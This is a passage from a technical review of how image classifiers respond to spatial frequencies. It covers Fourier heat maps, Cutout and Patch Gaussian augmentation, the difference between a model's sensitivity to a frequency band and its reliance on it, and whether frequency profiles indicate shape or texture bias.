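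This supports the finding that Cutout leaves the error at high frequencies high, but it is only a partial check. The map covers test error, not the first layer, and includes no model trained with Gaussian noise. Two of the researchers, Cubuk and Gilmer, had also worked on the Patch Gaussian paper. Random guessing among ten classes gives an error of 90 per cent, so the map could also hide a difference between two models that are both above 80 per cent.

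Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a variant of Patch Gaussian on ImageNet. They filled the patches with uniform noise to avoid training on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions, and tuned the method over 30 settings. The ResNet-50 had a clean error of 24.5 per cent, against 23.9 for ordinary training. This 0.6-point loss in accuracy is close to the 0.4 points that Lopes and colleagues found for Patch Gaussian on the same architecture, so noise patches probably reduce a ResNet-50's accuracy slightly.

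Merchant and colleagues also published heat maps, but these compare two sets of normalisation parameters within one network. Training with Cutout contributed to both sets, so the maps cannot show the effect of Cutout alone.

### Noise patches in FastDINOv2

The most recent work to build on Patch Gaussian is *FastDINOv2*, which speeds up the training of DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels. The first three quarters of training use only shrunken images, which lack fine detail. The last quarter uses full-size images with noise patches, for which the paper cites Lopes and colleagues.

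The patches may differ from Patch Gaussian's. The introduction describes replacing random patches with noise, which would be a form of Random Erasing. The methods section describes perturbing each pixel in a random square with a value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1. Adding such values to pixels between 0 and 1 would turn most of the square white. A mean of 1 makes more sense if the noise multiplies the pixel, which preserves average brightness but leaves dark areas almost free of noise. Patch Gaussian adds noise with mean zero, so it affects dark and mid-grey areas alike, apart from the effect of clipping.

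One experiment isolates the effect of the patches by training small DINOv2 models with and without them for 200 epochs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then fitting a linear classifier to each network's outputs. The patches raised clean accuracy from 73.5 to 74.1 per cent. Accuracy on four kinds of noise rose from 17–31 per cent to 45–50 per cent, while accuracy under Gaussian blur fell from 37.2 to 35.4 per cent. So patches can also make a transformer much more robust to noise without reducing its clean accuracy, which is the main practical claim that Lopes and colleagues made for CIFAR-10.

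The experiment does not show whether the frequency explanation applies here. The heat map in *FastDINOv2* compares ordinary DINOv2 with the complete new method, which also uses shrunken images, so it cannot isolate the effect of the noise patches. There is no heat map for a model trained with Cutout or with noise over the whole image. The paper's main text says that noise patches bias the model towards low frequencies, but a table caption says high frequencies. The accuracies fit the main text if a low-frequency bias means robustness to high-frequency noise.

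*FastDINOv2*, a paper from the main track of NeurIPS 2025, also repeats the claim that Cutout makes models emphasise high-frequency cues. It presents this as an established property of Cutout without testing it, and cites DeVries and Taylor, who did not measure spatial frequencies. Lopes and colleagues had drawn the conclusion from a few heat maps and filter pictures.

### Replication and transformers

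No later study seems to have repeated the full comparison of Cutout, Gaussian augmentation and Patch Gaussian on convolutional networks or transformers. Several have made heat maps of transformers for other purposes, and their results suggest that the same pattern may not hold for transformers.

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) compares a large vision transformer with a ResNet-50 and with BiT, a big convolutional network. A quarter of the cells had an error of at most 7 per cent in the transformer's map, 14.8 per cent in BiT's and 30.2 per cent in the ResNet-50's. The paper suggests that the difference may come from training on a larger data set before ImageNet, which only the transformer and BiT had. In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022), by contrast, a smaller transformer is highly sensitive to high-frequency noise, and a modified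 training method reduces that sensitivity. Training data and training method can change a transformer's map a great deal, so a study of augmentations would need to keep both fixed.

The closest thing to a Cutout experiment on transformers is a study of training without labels. In *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared contrastive learning with masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches. They found that masked image modelling uses high frequencies and contrastive learning uses low ones. This is consistent with the idea that hiding parts of an image favours fine detail, but they analysed frequencies in the network's internal representations, not its sensitivity to waves added to the input. The training tasks also differ, because a network that fills in a missing patch of fur has to represent the fur in detail,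 while a classifier trained with Cutout only has to identify the animal.

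## Sensitivity to a frequency and reliance on it

A Fourier heat map shows how much perturbing images at a given frequency increases a model's errors. It doesn't necessarily show which frequencies the model uses to recognise objects, although researchers often read it that way. Noise can cause errors at a frequency that carries no information about the class, and a model can depend on fine detail yet still classify images correctly when that detail is noisy.

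### Three definitions

Split an image x into x_b, the part that lies in frequency band b, and the rest. Write A for a trained model's accuracy, n_b for noise confined to the band, and A* for the accuracy of the best model that anyone could train on the band alone. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}=A(x)-A(x+n_b)$$

$$\text{reliance}=A(x)-A(x-x_b)$$

$$\text{usable information}=A^{*}(x_b)-\text{accuracy of guessing}$$

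Experimenters measure a model's sensitivity to a frequency band by adding a perturbation to the band, and its reliance on the band by removing the image content already there. Both are properties of one trained model, whereas the usable information in a band depends on the images and the type of network. Researchers estimate usable information by training a new network on filtered images. This gives a lower limit, since a better network might extract more from the same band.

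*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines reliance in much the same way for cues such as colour. It distinguishes reliance from preference, meaning which cue decides the answer when two cues conflict. Other papers use the word "reliance" differently. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to favour particular frequency bands. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, they infer a model's "reliance" from the spectrum of the adversarial changes that fool it. By the definitions above, that spectrum measures sensitivity.

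### Four imagined models

The two-wave example of cats and trucks can separate the three notions. In it, a low and a high wave are equally informative about the class, but the high wave is ten times fainter. Consider four models:

- The **low-only model** gives the high wave a weight of zero.
- The **ordinary model** has weights of 1 and 10, as in training without noise.
- The **comparing model** uses the same information, but it subtracts the background's fine detail from the object's, as in the example of the fur and the wall, so a wave added to the whole image cancels out.
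- The **leftover-weight model** learned from images with no high wave at all, perhaps because someone had enlarged them from small originals. It started with a weight of 10 for that wave. Since the weight never multiplied anything during training, nothing changed it (weight decay would slowly have shrunk it).

The accuracies follow from the same invented numbers as before, if the comparison costs the comparing model nothing on clean images.

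| | Clean images | ±1 added to the high wave | High wave removed | Best possible from the high wave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-only model | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary model | 92% | 50% | 84% | 84% |
| Comparing model | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| Leftover-weight model | 84% | 50% | 84% | 50% |

The ordinary and comparing models use the high wave, while the leftover-weight and low-only models don't. The results with added noise can't show this alone, because in them the ordinary model looks like the leftover-weight model and the comparing model looks like the low-only model.

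The size of the effect is also misleading. Noise lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by 42 percentage points, but removing the high wave lowers it by only 8. In a linear model, removing wave k lowers a typical score by w_k a_k, where w_k is the weight and a_k is the label signal. Adding a wave of size v changes the score by w_k v, which is v/a_k times as much, or ten times as much here. Since heat maps use the same v at every frequency, they tend to exaggerate how much a model depends on faint, fine detail.

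### The usual inference, premise by premise

The usual argument is that a model makes many errors under high-frequency noise, so it must use high-frequency cues. Written out in full, it needs three premises:

1. Noise in the high band causes errors.
2. It does so by hiding information about the class that the model would otherwise have taken from that band.
3. The model processes clean images in the same way as noisy ones.

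If all three premises hold, the model's accuracy on clean images depends on the high band. A heat map establishes only the first. The second is false for the leftover-weight model, because its images have nothing in the high band for noise to hide, and the noise only shifts the score. The ordinary model does use the high band, but the second premise is only partly true of it. Removing the band's information entirely lowers its accuracy by 8 points, so the other 34 points of the drop under noise come from the noise acting as false evidence. The third premise holds for all four models, but it would fail for a deep network that discounted fine detail only in images that look grainy.

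People also make the reverse argument, that a model with few errors under high-frequency noise does not use high frequencies. This assumes that noise disturbs any model that uses the band, and the comparing model is a counterexample. The Patch Gaussian model may be a real counterexample, since it tolerated high-frequency noise fairly well and still matched the baseline on high-pass images.

A model may not use a frequency band even when the band contains useful information. The low-only model, for example, does not use a wave from which another model could reach 84 per cent accuracy.

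### What a network can learn from one band

Yin and colleagues measured usable information by training ImageNet models on severely filtered images and testing them on images filtered in the same way. Models given only the lowest frequencies were over 30 per cent accurate, even though the images looked like blobs of colour. Models given only the highest frequencies reached about 50 per cent, using detail that people can barely see. Random guessing among the thousand classes would give 0.1 per cent.

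Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain a lot of usable information, so Yin and colleagues do not find it very surprising that models use such features. The information does make such use more likely, but the experiment cannot show that it happens, because the networks had nothing else to learn from. A network trained on whole images might ignore most of the fine detail.

In their tests with milder filters, a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with nothing above 7 cycles in either direction reached 92.4 per cent accuracy, against 96.3 per cent for one trained on unfiltered images. When Krishnamachari and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on unfiltered images and removed everything above 7 cycles from the test images only, its accuracy fell from 94.9 to 24.9 per cent. The networks differ, and one filter is square and the other round, but these differences can hardly explain why one loss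 is 4 points and the other 70. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model relies heavily on fine detail, even though a model trained without that detail can be almost as accurate.

Some of the 70-point loss may arise because blurred images are unfamiliar to a model trained only on sharp ones. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency* compared networks with people on a ten-category task. On the most strongly blurred images, a network trained only on sharp images did very poorly, while one trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp images outperformed people by about 10 per cent. A network trained first on blurred images and then on gradually sharper ones did no better than the network trained only on sharp images, so it had apparently lost what it first learned about blurred ones.

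*Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* found a similar result when testing networks on one band at a time. Networks trained on both blurred and sharp images recognised objects over a wider range of frequencies than the other models. A trained model therefore fails on a single band if the band is uninformative, but also if the model never learned to classify images without the other bands.

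### Removing a band from a trained model

Krishnamachari and colleagues measured both sensitivity and reliance in the same models. The two measures agree for a CIFAR-10 model that they trained with a penalty on sensitivity to frequencies above about 5 cycles. This model was trained without filtered images, but its accuracy fell only from 87.1 to 84.4 per cent when they removed everything above 7 cycles, so a model does not always need training on filtered images to classify them well.

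Sensitivity and reliance agree less well for other models. Krishnamachari and colleagues infer from the low-frequency sensitivity of adversarially trained models that they rely on coarse, global features. The CIFAR-10 results support this, since the adversarially trained model lost only 5.5 points of accuracy on the filtered images. On the ImageNet subset, however, removing everything above 20 cycles reduced its accuracy from 81.8 to 54.3 per cent, so it relied on the removed detail almost as much as the baseline did. One possible reason is that a model most sensitive to the lower part of a 112-cycle range may still need frequencies of 20 to 40 cycles.

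Another model was trained with a penalty on sensitivity to low and middle frequencies, which made it most sensitive to high ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 34.5 per cent with frequencies above the 7-cycle limit removed, almost ten points higher than the baseline's, although its sensitivity suggested that removing high frequencies would reduce its accuracy most.

Fine detail helps with some images and hurts with others, which average accuracy also hides. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The ordinary model correctly classified 5,002 images that the other model got wrong, and removing frequencies above 30 cycles cut its accuracy on these from 100 to 23.7 per cent. The adversarially trained model correctly classified 2,140 images that the ordinary model got wrong.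 When frequencies above 50 cycles were removed, the ordinary model classified 31.8 per cent of these correctly.

The filter corrected about 680 answers, but it caused about 4,900 new errors on the images that both models had classified correctly. Reliance as defined above is therefore the help that a band gives minus the harm it does. It is less clear that high frequencies in particular caused the harm. The ordinary model had misclassified all 2,140 images, so no change to them could lower its score, and trimming 2 per cent off the edges also removed about a third of the images from this group.

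Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail of a misclassified image with the coarse part of another image. The combined image received the same wrong label in only 0.17 per cent of pairs. Both models had classified the receiving images correctly, so their coarse parts may have been unusually hard to override. Still, the result suggests that fine detail affects the answer mostly in combination with the rest of its own image. If so, the reliance on each band need not add up to the total, unlike in a linear score.

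A similar procedure can measure a model's preference between frequency bands. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) combined the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of an image from another class, then varied the frequency that divided them. On grey CIFAR-10 images, a baseline ResNet-18 chose the two images' classes equally often when the division was at about 8.4 cycles. For a network also trained to represent images more as a mouse's visual cortex does, the division was at 5.9 cycles, so that network needed fewer of the low frequencies to choose their image's class. The test measures which band determines the model's choice when the two conflict, but the model might still need both bands to classify ordinary photographs.

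### Critical band masking

In critical band masking, researchers mask frequencies with noise to infer which ones an observer uses. According to *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, Solomon and Pelli used this method in 1994 to argue that people identify letters through one narrow frequency band, although letters contain a broad range. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applied it to photographs, testing 14 people and 76 trained networks.

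They used 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, boat and clock. They converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced the contrast to 20 per cent, so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white. They then added random noise to each image within a frequency band one octave wide, meaning that its upper limit was twice its lower one. The seven bands had centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image, and the four noise strengths had standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16.

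For each band, the threshold is the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues put the thresholds on a scale from 0, for a band where even the strongest noise was not enough, to 4, for one where the weakest noise was. They then fitted a bell curve to the seven values:

$$f(m)=H\,e^{-(m-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here m numbers the bands from 0 to 6, H is the height of the peak, and μ is its position. The curve is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves wide at half its height. This curve is called the observer's channel.

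The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and centred on about 40 cycles per image. The network channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide, which Subramanian and colleagues summarise as two to four times the human width. The networks included convolutional networks and transformers, trained with and without labels. Noise well above or below the human band barely affected people but caused the networks to fail.

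The exact widths are less certain than the direction of the difference. The human curve is about 2 at the bands centred on 28 and 56 cycles and almost 0 at the other five, so its peak of 4 lies between two bands, where nobody measured. Its width of one octave is the spacing between those two bands. Fitting each person separately gives an average width of 1.43 octaves, which would make the networks' curves 1.6 to 4.2 times as wide as the human one. Each network was also tested on only about 31 images for each combination of band and strength, so the standard error at 50 per cent accuracy is about 9 percentage points. Several quite different networks have identical curves.

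Subramanian and colleagues then compared the channels with shape bias, which is measured on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. It is the share of shape-or-texture answers that match the shape. Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias. Width alone explained 29 per cent of the variance in shape bias between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51 per cent. Among 76 independent networks, three unrelated measurements would explain only about 4 per cent. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although many of the networks are closely related and so not independent.

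Among adversarially trained networks, the three properties explained 66 per cent of the variance in robustness to adversarial changes. This is much weaker evidence, because the series had at most ten networks, and with ten, three unrelated measurements would explain about a third of the variance by chance. The more robust networks also had wider channels, the opposite of what one might expect. With a weaker attack, limited to 4/255 per pixel, width and robustness were no longer significantly linked. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the weaker attack could not distinguish between these networks because even mild adversarial training protected against it.

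The 50 per cent threshold may also have made some channels look wider. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and if a network starts near 50 per cent, a little noise in any band is enough to push it below the threshold. Subramanian and colleagues tried thresholds relative to each network's own clean accuracy and got very similar channels, but only for some of the networks.

### Whether masking reveals reliance

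Subramanian and colleagues interpret the channel as the frequencies that an observer uses for recognition, so they too infer reliance from the effects of noise. Their inference is safer in one respect than one from a heat map, because their ratio of image power to noise power is about the same in every frequency band, whereas in a heat map it varies. Their noise has equal power in every octave, as a photograph roughly does under the 1/f² rule.

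The second premise is still a problem because masking cannot distinguish noise that hides information from noise that adds false evidence. The networks had not trained on this kind of noise, while the people had 50 practice trials with feedback. A network's channel could therefore be wide partly because it includes bands where the unfamiliar noise misleads the network, even if the network used little information from those bands before the noise was added.

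Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014) tested the third premise, which they call "noise-invariant processing", directly in people in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*. They measured the faintest letters that three observers, all co-authors, could identify when either the letters or the noise around them was filtered. For letters of one intermediate size, filtering the letters gave an estimate of 0.67 octaves for the width of the frequency band used to identify them, while filtering the noise gave 2.1 octaves. For the largest letters, adding white noise to the filtered letters moved the centre of the band to frequencies 1.75 times as high, which shows that noise can change the band it is used to measure.

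In *Letter identification*, Oruc and Landy found that people switch to another frequency band if the noise is strong enough, and they argue that earlier experiments missed this because they used weak noise. An observer who can switch may lose little accuracy when noise covers a band they normally use, so masking would understate their reliance on it. Oruc and Landy also note that every band contains information that helps tell letters apart. People's narrow channel for letters therefore does not mean that the other frequencies are uninformative.

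Hall and colleagues found a threefold difference in width between two methods, which is as large as the typical difference between people and networks. A width measured with noise is therefore a poor estimate of the range of frequencies an observer relies on. The comparison between people and networks is still valid for sensitivity, because both faced the same noise.

Testing the same network with both added noise and weakened image content is a more direct check. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images. They applied each treatment to one frequency band, adjusting its strength so that every image changed by the same amount. Both treatments reduced accuracy most at about the same frequencies, where the models could also detect the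 faintest patterns. Noise reduced accuracy more than weakening the content did.

For these two models, sensitivity was a good guide to which frequency band mattered most. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues showed them as examples with a clear peak in sensitivity, and other models in the study had flatter or less regular curves. Because the filter changed each band by the same amount, it removed a smaller share of a high-energy band than of a low-energy one. The test therefore measures reliance per unit of image energy, and a model could depend more on a high-energy, low-frequency band as a whole than these results suggest.

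## Whether frequency differences show a preference for texture or shape

Differences in frequency sensitivity only partly match the preferences for texture or shape found in direct tests. High frequencies carry the fine detail in textures such as fur and brickwork, while low frequencies carry rough outlines, such as that of a cat in a blurred photograph. If high frequencies were equivalent to texture and low frequencies to shape, the heat maps would mean that networks trained with Gaussian noise go by shape and networks trained with Cutout go by texture. In direct tests, Gaussian noise does make a ResNet-50 choose shape more often, though it still chooses texture in most cases, and Cutout has no consistent effect.

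### Images with conflicting shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) introduced the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias. One of them has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent for this image, and the next most probable classes were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

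Style transfer creates the images by adjusting a picture until a trained network's responses to it have the same layout as its responses to the cat photograph and the same statistics as its responses to the elephant skin. These statistics measure which responses tend to occur together, regardless of position. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting test set of 1,280 images in 16 broad classes, made from 160 photographs for shape and 48 for texture. The shape and texture classes agree in 80 images and conflict in the other 1,200.

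If a network assigns n_s of these images to their shape class and n_t to their texture class, then

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

Shape bias excludes images that the network assigns to neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Kim and colleagues point out that a model that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right, so the two separate percentages, called the shape match and the texture match, are worth reporting too.

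### Shape bias after training with noise or Cutout

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this test to compare ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different augmentations. Each augmentation was applied to a random half of the training images. In the main experiment, the models were trained on random crops covering 8 to 100 per cent of each image. Another experiment used centre crops without flips.

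| Training images | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Random crops and Cutout | 21.4% | 12.3% | 45.2% | 76.9% |
| Random crops and Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 75.6% |
| Centre crops only | 25.2% | 15.2% | 45.1% | 69.7% |
| Centre crops and Cutout | 20.3% | 12.1% | 47.4% | 71.5% |
| Centre crops and Gaussian noise | 42.2% | 23.2% | 31.7% | 67.7% |

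Gaussian noise raised shape bias with both kinds of crop, partly because the model became better at naming the shape and partly because it became worse at naming the texture. But with random crops, the noise-trained model still gave more than two texture answers for every shape answer. Hermann and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's shape bias above 50 per cent only by combining noise with blur, colour distortion and larger crops, and applying them more often. That model's shape bias was 55.2 per cent, or 62.2 per cent after longer training, when its clean accuracy was down to 71.1 per cent.

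If differences in frequency sensitivity showed a preference for texture or shape, Cutout should have lowered shape bias. With random crops, Cutout raised shape bias by 1.9 points, but this could easily be chance. Only about 700 of the 1,200 answers matched either cue, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With centre crops, Cutout lowered shape bias by 4.9 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of test images. But small differences in training also affect shape bias. The same paper reports another centre-crop ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 28.4 per cent, 3.2 points above the baseline in the table.

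Occlusion may not have caused the fall in shape bias with centre crops. Rotating training images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees covers nothing up, yet it lowered shape bias about as much, to 19.1 per cent. Like Cutout, rotation made little difference with random crops.

One reason to take the fall seriously is that random cropping, which often cuts off part of an object as Cutout does, lowered shape bias in all four architectures that Hermann and colleagues tried. They suggest that cropping makes an object's overall shape less reliable than its texture. Cutout might do the same on a smaller scale. If so, its effect would be hard to see when random crops are also used, because the crops would already have caused most of the drop in shape bias.

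The best evidence that relying on low frequencies goes with a preference for shape comes from training with much heavier noise. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 78 per cent for a ResNet-50 trained with the kind of noise used in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21 per cent. The paper attributes the difference to an emphasis on low frequencies. However, the test images were noisy too. Noise hides fine detail first, so in an image of a cat with elephant skin, it would have covered much of the skin texture and left the cat's outline. The 78 per cent therefore reflects both the model and the noisy test, and is weaker evidence of how the model would classify clean images.

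### Why a frequency is not a cue

An outline contains high frequencies. Along a row of pixels that crosses from a black cat to a white wall, brightness changes in a sudden step. The amplitudes of the waves that make up a step fall roughly as 1/f, as they do in photographs generally. Removing the high frequencies turns the step into a gradual slope. A large, compact shape remains visible after this, but thin parts such as bicycle spokes or the legs of a distant bird are lost.

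Textures can be coarse, too, and their frequency in a picture depends on viewing distance, so no fixed frequency can separate texture from shape. If a zebra fills the picture and has ten stripes from one side to the other, the stripes have a frequency of about 10 cycles per image. From twice as far away, the same stripes are half as wide in the picture and have a frequency of about 20 cycles per image. Coarse textures may also explain how a noise-trained network can lose sensitivity to fine detail and still output "elephant" most of the time.

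The other augmentations that Hermann and colleagues tested also suggest that frequency sensitivity does not reliably indicate a preference for shape or texture. Sobel filtering keeps a picture's edges and removes its broad gradients, while Gaussian blur removes fine detail and keeps the gradients. With random crops, Sobel filtering and blur raised shape bias by similar amounts, to 24.8 and 25.2 per cent. Most of the rise with Sobel filtering came from a lower texture match, since the shape match went up by only 1.1 points. With centre crops, blur raised shape bias to 29.6 per cent and Sobel filtering left it unchanged.

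The cue-conflict test seems to depend on edges. Kim and colleagues compared how well many ImageNet models named the shape in cue-conflict images, objects from edges alone, and objects from silhouettes. Models that did well on the cue-conflict shapes also tended to do well on the edges, but the link with silhouettes was weak. A high shape bias may therefore partly reflect good use of edges, which contain high frequencies.

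Smoothing experiments show how much the two cues overlap. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels only where their values are similar, so it smooths fur but mostly leaves outlines alone. When Burgert and colleagues applied one to 800 ImageNet images, the share of energy at high frequencies fell to about half its original value, but the brightness gradients still correlated at 0.86 with those of the original images. A Gaussian blur cut the high-frequency share to 31 per cent and the correlation to 0.58. Blurring all the high frequencies thus damaged edges much more than removing only the part that looks like texture.

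### The choice of cutoff

Even the claim that a model prefers high or low frequencies depends on the cutoff between them. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They combined the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another, for example a shark and a clock, and asked the models which of 16 classes best described the result. The images were 448 pixels wide, so the highest frequency along each side was 224 cycles.

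| Cutoff as a share of the maximum | Cutoff in cycles per image | Answers that chose the low-frequency object |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | At most 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 34 | 42.1% to 60.4% |
| 0.3 | 67 | 92.7% to 96.4% |
| 0.5 and above | 112 and above | At least 99.9% |

*The ranges cover four models. The percentages leave out answers that named neither object.*

All four models appear to strongly prefer high frequencies at a cutoff of 0.05 and low frequencies at 0.3, even though the photographs are the same. The band from 11 to 67 cycles comes from one photograph at the lower cutoff and from the other at the higher cutoff, and the models nearly always choose the object in the photograph that supplies it. Neither object is reduced to only its shape or only its texture. At the lowest cutoff, for instance, the clock keeps everything above 11 cycles, which would include its rim and numerals.

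The size at which an observer sees an image also affects which object they choose. At a cutoff of 0.15, people chose the low-frequency object in 79.5 per cent of valid answers, more often than any of the models. But they viewed the images on their own mobile devices, and a small or distant picture hides fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues produced a similar effect in Gemma-4-E4B by having the model divide each image into at most 70 pieces instead of about 1,100. Its rate of choosing the low-frequency object rose from 42.1 to 80.5 per cent, although its weights stayed the same.

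Papers define "high" frequencies as inconsistently as "low" ones. Burgert and colleagues count everything more than 11 cycles from frequency zero as high, whereas Gavrikov and colleagues mostly use 34 cycles, on images of a different size. Researchers can avoid choosing a single threshold by reporting the cutoff at which a model is undecided, as Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues did for grey CIFAR-10 images.

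Gavrikov and colleagues also combined the strength of every wave in one photograph with the position of every wave in another. Every model chose the object from the photograph that supplied the positions in at least 98.7 per cent of valid answers, and people did so in 97.4 per cent. Models and people thus identify an object mainly by how its waves line up. A profile of sensitivity by frequency leaves out this alignment, so it cannot distinguish an outline from a patch of fur with the same wave strengths.

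### Removing one cue at a time

A network that prefers texture in cue-conflict images may still rely on shape in ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues found that shape information was present even in networks that mostly classified by texture. They trained simple classifiers on a ResNet-50's activations just before its final pooling step, and these identified the shape class of 66.2 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture class of 80.9 per cent. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to identify than texture.

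Burgert and colleagues therefore measured reliance by weakening one cue at a time in ordinary images. They chose 50 photographs in each of 16 classes, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and showed altered versions to networks and to 20 people. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

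| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. Across the full set of ImageNet classes, 88 per cent depended more on local shape than on texture. The lines between shuffled image pieces account for only some of the lost accuracy. When they drew the lines from an 8×8 shuffle over intact images, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 7 per cent when they shuffled the pieces.

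A good defence of the cue-conflict test is that the alterations are not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling on a 6×6 grid leaves only about 18 per cent of the shape. A network might lose much more accuracy if the filter removed texture as thoroughly as shuffling removes shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue and that the cues overlap.

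The two sides also define texture differently. The creases in elephant skin count as texture in a cue-conflict image, but Burgert and colleagues would class some of them as local shape. They object that style transfer gives texture an unfair advantage, because it carries over colour and pieces of outline along with the texture and spreads the texture across the background as well as the object. Their definition of texture includes high-frequency variation, and they use high-frequency energy to check that they have removed texture. Their results therefore cannot show independently that texture is a high-frequency cue.

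Both tests may be valid, because a ResNet-50 could depend on local shape in ordinary photographs and still follow texture when the two conflict, particularly if the texture fills the whole image. But the disagreement between the tests makes shape bias a weaker basis for claims about augmentation. Many of the textures are also evidently hard to recognise. In Hermann and colleagues' analysis of earlier data, people told to go by texture classified only 14.2 per cent of the cue-conflict images correctly, where guessing would give 6.25 per cent.

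Shape-bias scores also depend on which classes the models can choose from. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape in 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent when they could choose from all their classes. With a restricted list of classes, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Applied to these averages, the shape-bias formula gives 16 per cent with all classes and 40 per cent with the restricted list, a bigger difference than Gaussian noise made in either of Hermann and colleagues' experiments. Hermann and colleagues' comparison of augmentations is still informative because they scored every model in the same way, but the absolute percentages are less reliable.

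Kim and colleagues propose testing shape and texture in separate images and scoring each on its own. They define shape as structure that does not repeat and texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and neither definition refers to frequency.

The suppression results provide little evidence about the effect of occlusion by itself. The modern ResNet-50, which was trained with Random Erasing, kept far more of its accuracy on shuffled images than the basic one, but its training also differed in many other ways. MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network also trained with Random Erasing, kept only 22 per cent of its accuracy.

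### Cue use in medical and satellite images

The cues a network uses also depend on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on several medical and satellite data sets. The medical models generally depended more on colour than models of everyday photographs did, though this varied between data sets. The satellite models depended more on texture, probably because classes such as fields and residential areas consist largely of repeating patterns.

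In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues kept even the subject of the images constant. They photographed slices of prostate tissue both in ordinary colour, after staining, and in infrared, with ten channels, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set of images to detect tumours. They then suppressed one frequency band or distorted one cue at a time and measured how much each model's predictions changed.

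With stained tissue, frequencies above 56 cycles accounted for 51 per cent of the total response, and colour, texture and shape each contributed more than 20 per cent. With infrared images, over 70 per cent of the response came from frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Colour, meaning the relative strength of the ten channels, accounted for 79 per cent of the response to the three cues for these images, shape for 20 per cent and texture for 1 per cent, so the strong response to low frequencies did not show a preference for shape. When Oh and colleagues averaged each infrared image into a single uniform colour and retrained the model, test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

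The infrared images did contain the finer information. Oh and colleagues used a network to convert them into imitation stained images, and a classifier trained on these reached 83.2 per cent accuracy, against 76.4 per cent for the infrared model. High frequencies accounted for 56 per cent of its response, compared with 8 per cent for the infrared model. Their explanation is that infrared colour alone classifies most training images correctly, so training does little to develop other cues. Covering parts of the infrared images with Cutout did not solve the problem, since it raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, well within the measurement uncertainty. A square hides some of the tissue, but the visible tissue usually has much the same colour.

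## Whether frequency sensitivity explains robustness

A model that is insensitive to a band of spatial frequencies should withstand image corruptions whose energy lies mostly in that band. Yin and colleagues proposed this to explain why Gaussian augmentation helps with some common corruptions and hurts with others. The explanation fits the results for noise and pixelation fairly well and those for blur only partly, and it led to a prediction about fog that failed.

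### The frequency content of a corruption

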